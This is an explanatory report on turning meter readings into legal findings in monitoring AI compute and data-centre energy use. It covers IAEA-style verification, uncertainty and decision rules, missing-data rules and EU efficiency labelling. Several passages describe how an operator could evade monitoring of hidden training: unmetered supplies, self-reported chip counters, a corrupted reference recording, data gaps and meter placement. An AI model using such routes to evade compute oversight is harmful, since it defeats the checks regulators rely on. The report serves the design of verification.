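# Agreeing what measured signals mean in the monitoring of AI computing and energy use

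## What must be agreed before a meter reading can count in law?

Data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models use large amounts of electricity, and governments have begun to write rules about both the electricity and the computing. Because a regulator cannot watch a computation happen, these rules depend on signals, which are physical or metered quantities recorded over time, such as the power a building draws or the current flowing into a chip. A signal has no legal meaning of its own, so before a reading can count for or against anyone, the parties have to agree what quantity it stands for, how accurate it must be, who may check it and who decides when they disagree.

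The operator runs the facility and makes formal statements, called declarations, about what the facility contains, consumes or computes. The verifier checks those declarations, and may be a regulator, an auditor or an international inspectorate. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, broadly describes verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

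### Electricity and computing

Power is the rate at which a facility uses electricity, and energy is the total amount it uses over a period. A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts (MW) uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour and 2,400 MWh in a day. Someone must therefore specify the interval a 100 MW reading covers before it can be converted into an energy total.

Computing has the same pair of quantities, a rate and a total. AI models run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a job in total FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that an agreement could set its limit in either unit. As a rule of thumb, they say a 10 MW site corresponds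 to roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, so a 100 MW site corresponds to about 100,000.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by repeatedly running data through it. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Training a leading model takes a lot of hardware for a long time. An older Nvidia chip, the A100, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). At that speed, 100,000 of them would need about 37 days to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold above which a US executive order for a time required developers to report a model. Actual training runs commonly reach about half the theoretical peak, so training would take more like ten weeks.

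Training leaves physical traces because every operation switches transistors on the chip, and every switch uses energy. A chip's power draw is roughly the energy used per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, plus an overhead for things such as idle circuits and cooling. Tens of thousands of chips working for weeks produce a load that is hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes site power, which utilities already meter, as a coarse proxy for computing, and notes that large training runs show up as sustained high draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current feeding a GPU while it idled, trained and ran inference, and could pick out training that an operator had interleaved with declared inference.

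The power trace is still ambiguous. Climate simulations and financial modelling also keep chips busy for long periods. The energy used per operation also varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator who halves the energy per operation can double the rate of operations without changing the power draw.

### One reading, four meanings

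Take a single data centre. Between two and three in the afternoon the meter at its grid connection shows an average of 100 MW.

The electricity supplier's contract is for energy delivered. The supplier therefore multiplies the 100 MWh reading by the price, say $60 per MWh, and bills $6,000 regardless of what the chips were doing.

An efficiency rule also requires a measurement of the energy used by the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the computing equipment used 80 of the 100 MWh, the PUE for that hour is 1.25. An annual figure would require both measurements for every other hour of the year, and the grid meter measures only the data centre's total.

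Suppose the operator had promised the grid company to cut its load by 20 MW that afternoon, and the meter read 100 MW. The operator kept its promise if the site would otherwise have drawn 120 MW. If the site would have drawn 100 MW anyway, the operator cut nothing. No meter can measure the load that would have occurred, so the parties must agree beforehand how to estimate it.

Finally, suppose that, under an AI agreement, the operator has declared that 60,000 chips are running inference and the rest of the site is switched off. By the rule of thumb above, those chips account for about 60 MW. The other 40 MW could be powering about 40,000 more chips, which might be training something undeclared. It could also be due to inefficient cooling or a declared workload that draws more power than expected. A reading outside what the declaration allows gives the verifier a reason to ask questions but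 does not establish a breach.

### From signal to finding

Only the last of these cases involves a suspected violation, but all four go through much the same steps. Monitoring means collecting signals, verification means judging a declaration against them, and enforcement means responding to a violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put declarations before verification and possible enforcement after it, and observe that nuclear diplomacy divides the labour in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and refers apparent non-compliance to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

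The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model text for those inspections. It is a good guide to the chain because this one legal document covers nearly all of it, from calibrating instruments to arbitrating disputes.

The parties begin by defining the measurand, the exact quantity they want to know, with its boundary, unit and period. Most of the argument is about the boundary. A meter at the grid connection counts the cooling plant and the office lights, which a meter at the server rack leaves out. Baker and colleagues expect finer measurement to give smaller errors, since the verifier no longer has to estimate the cooling load and subtract it. Finer measurement also costs more, because a few standard meters can cover a whole site, while measuring each chip may mean altering the design of the servers and fitting thousands of devices.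 Operators also have commercial reasons to care about the boundary. Under the IAEA text, a state can ask for a special accounting area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that inspectors can balance inputs against outputs.

The parties must next agree on the instrument. Somebody has to choose it, calibrate it against a standard of known accuracy, and seal it so that tampering leaves a mark. Under the IAEA text, a state's measurement system must conform to the latest international standards or match them in quality. Inspectors may check the calibration, and may attach seals where the detailed arrangements with that state provide for them. Industrial emitters in Europe face comparable duties under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which sets the rules for measuring greenhouse gases in the EU's carbon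 market. The amended text (European Union, 2024) requires operators to compare their calibration results with the permitted uncertainty at least once a year, with a safety factor for wear in service. The parties can disagree about the permitted error, who pays, and what to do with earlier readings when a calibration fails.

Readings must then be preserved unaltered until someone needs them, which is known as custody. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for the data traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips. The verifier captures the traffic, computes a hash of it (a short code that changes if the data change) and adds a timestamp. If questioned later, the operator must show that its declared work corresponds to the hashed record. The same precaution would suit a power trace. The parties must also agree how long to keep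 the records; the period in the IAEA text is at least five years.

Gaps in the record also need a rule, because an instrument can fail at a time that benefits the operator. When an emitter lacks a valid hour of data on the concentration of a gas, the European Union requires it to substitute the average concentration plus twice the standard deviation. For a data centre whose hourly load averages 100 MW with a standard deviation of 4 MW, the same formula would enter 108 MW for each missing hour, so the operator would seldom gain from a broken meter. Whether a high substitute is cautious depends on the quantity being measured. In a PUE calculation, a high substitute for missing computing energy lowers the ratio and makes the operator look more efficient.

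The verifier can now compare the record with the operator's declaration or with a reference, meaning recordings of known, permitted activity. The declaration may be false or too vague to test, and the reference may have been corrupted while it was being recorded. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the reference, the monitor can later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on the declared work.

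A decision rule turns the comparison between a reading and a limit into "complies", "does not comply" or "investigate". If the limit is 99 MW and the meter is accurate to 2 per cent, a reading of 100 MW means the true load could be above or below the limit, so the parties need to decide in advance which of them the uncertainty counts against. Under the IAEA text, the measurers do not make this judgement. In their technical conclusion, they state how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and the limits of accuracy.

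An alarm leads to an investigation, and disputes at this stage are usually over how far the verifier may go. Baker and colleagues list responses from least to most burdensome: a request for clarification, a closer look at the suspect facility, more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, a temporary shutdown of some or all of the chips, and partial penalties. Under the similar progression in the nuclear text, the agency can ask the state to clarify its reports and, if the explanations are inadequate, can seek a special inspection after consulting the state. An operator may refuse to cooperate, so the parties can agree in advance to treat refusal as a violation in itself or to presume the worst from it.

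The chain ends in a finding, a decision by a body with the authority to make it. The wording of the required finding greatly affects how much evidence is enough. Under the IAEA text, the agency's governing board can act on a finding that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", without finding that the state diverted nuclear material. The board must take account of how much assurance the inspections have given, and must allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Still, much of the burden of uncertainty falls on the state. If an AI agreement copied this formula, the unexplained 40 MW might be enough for a finding, provided the operator had been asked to account for it and had failed to do so. It would fall well short under a rule that required proof of a training run.

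Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into rules, technical mechanisms, and an institution that enforces the rules, resolves disputes and penalises violations. Most of the steps above need all three. A better meter would reduce the error in the 100 MW figure, but it would not settle what load the operator had promised to shed or which board may declare a breach.

### Whose instrument?

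How strong a reading is as evidence also depends on who controls the device that produced it. AI chips already report their own power draw, temperature and level of use through built-in counters. These are cheap and detailed, and may be enough between parties who trust each other. They are weak evidence against an operator with something to hide, because they sit on chips the operator controls and report through software it can alter. Kimpson and colleagues argue that to rely on them, a verifier would need tamper-resistant ways of reading them and monitoring software that can prove its own integrity, and neither yet exists in the required form. A separate meter on the power feed avoids this problem because its readings reach the verifier without passing through the operator's chips or software.

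Owning the meter is not enough, because an operator could draw unmetered power through a second cable or from a generator. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden supplies and roughly checking the metered power against the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building. The operator, in turn, may worry that a device installed by a rival government might record more than power. Borrowing from IAEA practice, Baker and colleagues propose letting the operator examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions, and having inspectors read the logs on site while the operator watches.

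Existing law allows readings from instruments that are not the verifier's own. The European Union accepts readings from an emitter's own meters if the emitter has assessed their uncertainty and meets the required level. The emitter must switch to a meter outside its control when that meter allows at least equal accuracy, gives more reliable results and is less exposed to control risks. Invoices qualify as a source only if they come from a commercial transaction between two independent trade partners. Independence matters because the seller loses money when a reading is too low and the buyer loses money when it is too high, so each has a reason to catch errors that favour the other. For a domestic rule on data centres, the utility's billing meter is an obvious candidate. However, a foreign government checking a treaty might doubt that a state-owned utility and a state-backed data centre are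 independent of each other.

Under the IAEA text, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the agency tests them with independent measurements. Another IAEA document lists power monitors among inspectors' surveillance devices, and the operator's measurement system among the things inspectors verify. An AI agreement could work the same way, with the chips' counters supplying detail and an outside meter limiting how far their readings can differ from the true values.

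An outside power meter cannot confirm that the declared computation ran, even if its readings are perfect. Kimpson and colleagues therefore assume in their analysis both that nobody can forge the power trace and that the declared computation ran. Checking the second assumption requires other methods, such as re-execution, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work on trusted equipment and compares the result with the declared one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly says that tamper-detecting power meters could provide assurance about their measurements and their own unbroken operation, but not about anything internal to the computation.

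## How does an uncertain measurement become a yes-or-no decision?

Even a sealed, calibrated meter gives readings that differ from the true load by an unknown amount. Regulators regularly have to turn such readings into yes-or-no decisions, for instance when they check grocery scales, waste water or the speed of cars. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) adopted from a joint committee of measurement bodies.

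### The chance that a site exceeded its cap

Averaging reduces random errors because they differ from one reading to the next. It does not reduce systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated sensor, because they push every reading the same way. If 24 hourly readings each carry an independent random error of about 1 MW, the error in the daily average is only about 0.2 MW. If the 1 MW error comes from a bad calibration instead, the daily average is still wrong by 1 MW.

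The standard uncertainty, written *u*, combines both kinds of error in one number. It is the standard deviation of the values the true quantity might have, given the measurement. If those values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the reading about 68 per cent of the time, and within two about 95 per cent. Many certificates and regulations quote twice the standard uncertainty. "Accurate to 2 per cent" might therefore mean a standard uncertainty of 1 per cent or 2 per cent, so an agreement has to specify which.

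Suppose a rule caps a site's average load in any hour at 100 MW, and the meter shows 101 MW with a standard uncertainty of 1 MW. Assume that the errors are normal, that someone has already corrected the known systematic ones, and that nobody knew much about the load beforehand. Then

P(load above cap) = Φ((reading − cap) / *u*) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. There is an 84 per cent chance that the site exceeded the cap and a 16 per cent chance that it complied.

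These assumptions matter a lot. If long experience with the site had led both sides to expect about 98 MW, with a standard deviation of 1 MW, the expectation and the reading would deserve equal weight. The best estimate would then be 99.5 MW, with a standard uncertainty of 0.7 MW, and the chance of a breach would drop to 24 per cent. An operator with a clean record would want that record included in the calculation. A verifier could reply that the record consists of the operator's own declarations, which the meter is there to test.

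The shape of the distribution can also change the decision. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* describes a chemical test with a limit of 2 nanograms per gram, in which the laboratory had to be 95 per cent sure of a violation before declaring one. A sample measured 3.3. Assuming a skewed (lognormal) distribution, the laboratory could declare a violation only above 3.6, so the sample passed. With a normal distribution, the threshold would have been about 3.2, and the sample could have failed.

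### Where to draw the line

The simplest decision rule compares the reading directly with the limit, without adjusting for uncertainty, so a reading of 100 MW or less complies and anything more does not. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. For a reading very close to the limit, the decision is wrong about half the time. Parties who use this rule therefore usually also agree on a maximum uncertainty for the measurement.

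The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which someone acts. Putting the margin above the limit protects the operator. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent and want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, so they issue tickets only from 107 km/h. For the power cap, if the rule allows a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful finding, the margin must be 1.64 standard uncertainties, which puts the threshold for action at about 101.6 MW. The reading of 101 MW would not be enough, despite the 84 per cent chance of a breach.

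Putting the margin below the limit makes the operator prove compliance. With the same 5 per cent tolerance, the site would pass only if its meter showed less than about 98.4 MW.

| Decision rule | Site passes at readings up to | Result at 101 MW | Who gets the benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 98.4 MW | Fails | Verifier |
| Simple acceptance | 100 MW | Fails | Neither |
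| Guarded rejection | 101.6 MW | Passes | Operator |

In measurement guides, the consumer's risk is the chance of passing a bad item, and the producer's risk is the chance of failing a good one. In monitoring, the verifier and the people it protects bear the consumer's risk, while the operator bears the producer's risk. With a given instrument, moving the pass-fail line reduces one risk but increases the other. Under the 101.6 MW rule, a site that actually draws 101 MW fails in only about a quarter of the hours tested. An operator who knows the margin can treat it as extra allowance.

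Wrongful alarms add up as tests are repeated. With a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful alarm in each hourly test, a site that runs at exactly 100 MW all year would produce about 438 of them in 8,760 tests. To reduce that number, the parties could set a stricter threshold for each hour or test a longer average. A longer average would hide short peaks, which is acceptable if the cap is meant to limit annual energy use but much less so if it is meant to protect a local grid.

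A verifier can also use two thresholds. In OIML's example of a screening test for a banned steroid in farm animals, a result above the first threshold makes the sample suspect and leads to a confirmation test. For the power cap, readings below 98.4 MW could count as compliance, readings above 101.6 MW could count as a breach, and anything in between could lead to an investigation.

### How accurate are electricity meters?

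Meters for large sites are considerably more accurate than the example suggests. The international standard for them, IEC 62053-22, defines accuracy classes by the largest error permitted. The limit is 0.2 per cent for a class 0.2S meter and 0.5 per cent for a class 0.5S meter when voltage and current are in step and the current is at least 5 per cent of its nominal value. The limits double at smaller currents, down to 1 per cent of nominal.

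A laboratory also makes a yes-or-no decision from an uncertain measurement when it tests whether a meter meets its accuracy class. Under one rule from legal metrology, reported by OIML, the laboratory uses simple acceptance, but the test's expanded uncertainty (twice the standard uncertainty) must be no more than a third of the permitted error. To pass a class 0.2S meter, the laboratory would need an expanded uncertainty of no more than about 0.07 per cent.

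On a 100 MW supply, transformers scale down the current and voltage before they reach the meter, and add errors of their own. Suppose the meter, the current transformer and the voltage transformer can each have an independent error of up to 0.2 per cent, with every error in that range equally likely. The combined standard uncertainty is then about 0.2 MW, and under the 5 per cent rule, action would start at 100.3 MW. Meters also become less accurate with age. The European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), a non-binding guide to the rules of the EU carbon market, notes that the permitted error for an instrument in service is significantly higher than for a new one.

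An uncertainty of 1 MW or more is therefore more likely to come from estimating and subtracting the cooling load than from a good meter at the grid connection. A better grid meter would hardly reduce it.

### When nearly everyone complies

Even a good test produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 sites, of which 10 are in breach. The test has a detection rate of 95 per cent, so it flags 9.5 of the 10 on average. It has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it also flags 9.9 of the 990 compliant sites. Slightly more than half of the alarms are false.

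OIML works through a similar case with electrical resistors, of which 90 in every 100 meet their specification. Inspection rejects nine of the ten bad ones but also seven good ones, so about 44 per cent of the rejects are good. A manufacturer can scrap those seven, but a regulator who treated every alarm as a finding of wrongdoing would punish innocent operators about half the time.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 100 of the 1,000 sites were in breach, the same test would give 95 true alarms and 9 false ones. If only one site were in breach, the test would give about ten false alarms for each true one. The verifier usually does not know how many sites are in breach, and the parties have an interest in different estimates.

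A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. In that case, repeating the test on the flagged sites would leave about 9.0 true alarms and 0.1 false ones, but would miss one breach in ten overall. If an old cooling plant set off the first alarm, though, it will probably set off the second, so the follow-up should measure something different. False alarms are a bigger problem for monitors that look for hidden training in power traces, because they may test many short time windows at each site.

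### Missing data

When a reading is missing, the choice of substitute affects how hard operators try to keep their monitors working.

US power stations have to measure pollutants such as sulphur dioxide (SO<sub>2</sub>) in their chimneys continuously. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the government's online code of regulations, bases the substitute for a missing hour on the length of the gap and the monitor's past reliability. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires the owner to keep calculating the percentage of time for which valid data are available. The right-hand column of this table applies the SO<sub>2</sub> rule to an imaginary data centre that could draw at most 150 MW. Its hourly loads are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of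 4 MW.

| Data available | Length of gap | Substitute for each missing hour | Data centre equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap | About 100 MW |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 105 MW |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap | About 100 MW |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 107 MW |
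| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | About 113 MW |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest potential value | 150 MW |

The two percentile rows instead use the average of the hours before and after the missing data if that average is higher. An honest operator with a brief fault therefore loses almost nothing, while one whose monitor keeps failing is eventually treated as if the plant were running at its worst. The EU formula described earlier, however, adds the same margin to every missing hour.

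The US rules also cover cases where a high substitute is not the cautious one. High oxygen readings reduce the calculated heat input, so substitutes for missing oxygen readings come from the bottom of the range. A plant that can show its pollution controls were working during the gap may use a milder substitute. A data centre might similarly offer its cooling records as evidence of what it was doing while the power meter was down.

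Copying these rules for AI would be risky, because they are designed to keep an annual total accurate, while an AI verifier may be looking for a single event. An operator with 95 per cent availability over a year could lose 18 separate days of data and fill each gap with the average of the hours on either side. On 100,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, running at half their peak speed, 18 days is enough for about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If the aim is to detect hidden training, even a gap of a few hours may need to trigger an alarm.

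The EU carbon market sets fewer formulas and relies more on advance approval. When data are missing, the operator of an industrial plant must make a conservative estimate using a written method. Corrections to faulty data must avoid underestimating emissions, and the European Union wants the criteria for rejecting data fixed in advance as far as possible. Fixing them in advance matters for any disputed signal, because an operator who can choose afterwards which readings were faulty can usually find a reason to discard unfavourable ones. If a fuel supplier fails to submit a verified report on time, the authority makes its own conservative estimate.

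### Paying for accuracy

The EU market also limits the uncertainty of measurements. It sorts them into tiers by their uncertainty over a calendar year, expressed as a 95 per cent interval. For the quantity of fuel burned, the maximum uncertainty is 7.5 per cent in tier 1, 5 per cent in tier 2, 2.5 per cent in tier 3 and 1.5 per cent in tier 4. Plants emitting more than 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year must in principle reach the highest tier for all but their smallest fuel flows. Smaller plants may use less accurate methods.

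An operator can get permission to use a lower tier by showing that the required one would cost too much. The test compares the yearly cost of the better instrument with

€80 × annual emissions in tonnes × reduction in uncertainty.

In the European Commission's example, a plant emitting 120,000 tonnes a year can choose between two meters. The better one costs €30,000 more and lasts five years, so it adds €6,000 a year. It reduces the uncertainty from 2.8 per cent to the 2.5 per cent limit of tier 3, an improvement worth €28,800 a year under the formula. The authority can therefore insist on the better meter. Improvements costing less than €4,000 a year in total automatically count as reasonable, except at the smallest plants, where the threshold is €1,000.

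Once the authority has approved the method, the calculation no longer includes the uncertainty. The Commission's guide points out that an operator cannot hand over "N ± x%" emission allowances, only N. This is simple acceptance with a ceiling on the uncertainty, and it works reasonably well for a tax-like charge because random errors partly cancel out over many plants and years. A data-centre energy report could follow the same model. The model suits a ban on certain training runs less well, because overcounting elsewhere does not offset a missed breach.

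### Testing a difference against its own uncertainty

Nuclear inspectors face something closer to the AI problem. They want to know whether anyone has removed material, and at many plants they have to infer this from a small difference between large measured quantities. DOE's *Material unaccounted for*, a US Department of Energy glossary entry, gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the physical stock at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book stock, the amount that should be there according to the records, so MUF, or material unaccounted for, is book stock minus measured stock.

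If a plant keeps all its material in identifiable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, inspectors can count the items, so MUF should be zero. MUF is almost never zero at a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because every term has a measurement error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, which the IAEA calls hold-up. The IAEA notes that operators mainly estimate hold-up from models, which are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard uncertainty, which combines the errors in all four terms.

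The detection goal determines how small that uncertainty needs to be. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for separated plutonium the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 95 per cent, the standard uncertainty of MUF could be at most 8 / 3.29, or about 2.4 kg.

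A large plant can easily miss this target. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year might have a standard uncertainty of 1 per cent, or 80 kg, in its annual balance. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, inspectors could raise an alarm only if the MUF exceeded 132 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then set off an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than no loss would.

If the uncertainty shrank in proportion to the material processed, balancing the accounts every month would reduce it to about 7 kg. Inspectors would then have a 33 per cent chance of noticing 8 kg that disappeared within one month. But 12 independent tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would give a plant where nothing was stolen a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also take less than a kilogram each month. This is why inspectors also use seals and cameras.

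An AI data centre combines both kinds of plant. Chips are items, so a verifier can count them and should expect the count to match the declaration. Power is a bulk quantity, and some of it will always be unaccounted for. In the earlier example, 60,000 declared chips accounted for about 60 MW of a 100 MW reading. If that estimate has a standard uncertainty of 6 MW, measurement error cannot plausibly explain the remaining 40 MW, although inefficient cooling still might. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the verifier would investigate any unexplained load above about 10 MW. It would then detect an 8 MW load from 8,000 hidden chips only 38 per cent of the time. A hidden load would have to be about 20 MW to give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

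This depends on both sides calculating the uncertainty in the same way, which safeguards specialists had trouble doing even among themselves. *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis* (2022) grew out of expert discussions that showed a need to reconcile the methods of laboratory analysts, specialists in non-destructive measurement and the people who evaluate the data.

### Which choices are political?

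Engineers can estimate a meter's uncertainty, and statisticians can work out the threshold that gives a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but neither can say whether 5 per cent is the right rate. OIML calls the choice of limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of getting them wrong.

Let *F* be the harm done by a wrongful finding and *M* the harm done by a missed breach. To minimise expected harm, a verifier should act when the probability of a breach is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The ratio of *F* to *M* is the only part of this rule that does not come from arithmetic or measurement. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, which gives simple acceptance at 100 MW. If a wrongful finding is 19 times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold is 95 per cent, and the verifier acts above 101.6 MW. If a missed breach is four times as bad as a wrongful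 finding, the threshold is 20 per cent, and the verifier acts above 99.2 MW.

The EU carbon market can calculate what better data is worth because allowances have a price. There is no market price for a hidden training run, and governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about *M*. They may more easily agree on different thresholds for different consequences, since a request for records harms an innocent operator much less than a public finding of breach. With the thresholds above, a reading of 99.5 MW would justify requesting records, while a finding of breach based on the meter alone would require a reading above 101.6 MW.

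## What must data centres report about energy, and who checks it?

Data centres in the European Union send energy figures to a central database once a year, and from August 2027 the larger ones are due to receive public grades from A to G. EU data centres used about 68 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* cites a forecast of 114 for 2030. The energy grade is based on two meter readings, and the boundaries between grades are sharp, so where the readings are taken matters a good deal.

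Article 12 of the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make the owners and operators of data centres publish information about the centres' energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. It covers data centres whose installed computing equipment has a nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), which a few hundred AI chips are enough to reach. The threshold depends on the equipment's rating, so a site must report even if its chips are idle.

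### What operators report

Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They give the site's total energy use, the energy used by its computing equipment and the energy from backup generators. They also report water use, reused heat, renewable energy, cooling temperatures, and server and storage capacity.

Four indicators follow from these figures. The example in the table is a data centre that draws an average of 100 MW over the year, including 81 MW for computing. It takes in 213,000 cubic metres of water, passes a tenth of its energy to neighbours as heat, and gets half its energy from renewable sources.

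| Indicator | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy / computing energy | 1.23 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Water taken in / computing energy | 0.30 litres per kWh |
| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Heat reused off site / total energy | 0.10 |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy / total energy | 0.50 |

To measure total energy, operators must meter every supply to the site, including backup generation, before the switchgear that selects between them. They must also count fuel burned for cooling. The metering requirement prohibits an unmetered second cable, but the regulation does not provide for anyone to check the site for one.

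The regulation takes its method for measuring computing energy from a European standard, EN 50600-4-2. The meters go at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed equipment that keeps servers running through a power cut. Sites without a UPS can measure at the units that distribute power to the racks, or at a point they specify themselves.

### How moving a meter changes the grade

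The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March 2026, set out the classes for the label.

| Class | PUE | WUE |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | Up to 1.25 | Up to 0.2 |
| C | Up to 1.35 | Up to 0.4 |
| D | Up to 1.5 | Up to 0.6 |
| E | Up to 1.7 | Up to 0.8 |
| F | Up to 1.9 | Up to 1.0 |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

With a PUE of 1.23, the example site gets a B for energy. Suppose its UPS loses 4 per cent of the power passing through it, and the cables and distribution units lose another 2 per cent before the power reaches the racks. The same building, running the same work, then has three possible PUEs:

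| Where the computing meter sits | Computing load | PUE | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS input | 84.4 MW | 1.19 | B |
| UPS output | 81.0 MW | 1.23 | B |
| Racks | 79.4 MW | 1.26 | C |

The Commission revised the draft in July 2026 and moved this meter. Operators would have to measure computing energy at the racks, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the revision by the law firm Linklaters. Linklaters expects this to improve PUE values, but it would make them worse. A meter at the rack leaves out the losses upstream of it, so measured computing energy falls and the ratio rises. The example site would drop to a C even if its equipment and energy use stayed the same.

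The example site could regain its B through another of the new rules. Waste heat is often too cool for a district heating network, so some sites use heat pumps to raise its temperature. Both drafts let operators subtract the energy these heat pumps use from the site's total. If the example site uses 2 MW for heat pumps, its PUE becomes 98 / 79.4, or 1.23.

Meter errors matter less, except near a boundary between label grades. Suppose a site's true PUE is 1.245 and it uses two class 0.5S meters. If the grid meter reads 0.5 per cent high and the computing meter reads 0.5 per cent low, the calculated PUE is 1.258 and the site gets a C. If both meters read 0.5 per cent high, the errors cancel. The March annexes include no guard band, so the label is based on the calculated PUE with no margin for meter error, a rule known as simple acceptance.

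Deliberate errors are more worrying, because even a small one can change a rating. An operator with a PUE of 1.26 could get a B by overstating its computing energy by 0.8 per cent. Understating total energy is harder to hide, since the electricity supplier has its own meter. Often nobody outside the company has a stake in the computing figure. The exception is a colocation site, where customers install their own servers in someone else's building and may pay for metered power.

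The March draft also contains a unit error in its definition of WUE. The 2024 regulation calculates WUE in cubic metres per megawatt-hour, which is the same as litres per kilowatt-hour. The draft changed the energy unit to kilowatt-hours but left the water in cubic metres. Under its literal wording, a site using 2 litres per kilowatt-hour would score 0.002 and get an A instead of a G. Linklaters gives the July classes in litres per kilowatt-hour, which is clearly the unit the Commission meant.

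### Is the label law yet?

The European Commission adopted the label on 21 September 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to object, extendable by two more. They cannot amend the text. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) described the regulation as still under scrutiny on 9 November. If neither body objects, the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and the database must issue the first labels by 15 August 2027.

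A poor grade carries no penalty in itself, but Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use the labels. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026. Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* reports that a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027 and that PUE is among the candidate measures. If a PUE limit becomes binding, a difference of 0.03 between two measuring points could determine whether an operator has to rebuild its cooling system.

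### Matching renewable energy by place and time

The renewable share depends on contracts as well as meters. A data centre can generate its own renewable electricity, sign a long-term power purchase agreement with a generator, or buy guarantees of origin. A guarantee of origin is a certificate showing that a generator produced one megawatt-hour from a renewable source. Generators can sell it separately from the electricity, and the buyer "retires" it so that nobody else can count it.

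Under the 2024 regulation, a site counts all the certificates it has bought and retired, regardless of when or where the electricity was generated. Suppose the 100 MW site runs day and night, using 2,400 MWh a day, and buys certificates from solar farms that produce 300 MW for eight hours a day. The farms also generate 2,400 MWh, so the site's REF is 1, even if gas plants supply it all night. If certificates counted only when generation and consumption coincided, the site could count just 100 MW of the solar output during those eight hours, or 800 MWh a day, and its REF would be 0.33.

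The March draft would have applied such a rule, requiring certificates to match consumption in 15-minute periods and to come from the same bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale electricity price. The generating plant could be no more than ten years old. The time and place conditions applied only where a member state issued certificates with that much detail. Contracts in place by 15 May 2026 were exempt from the age limit until they ended or came up for renewal. Power purchase agreements were exempt from the time and place conditions. The law firm Arthur Cox suggests this was because such agreements at least guarantee that new plants are built.

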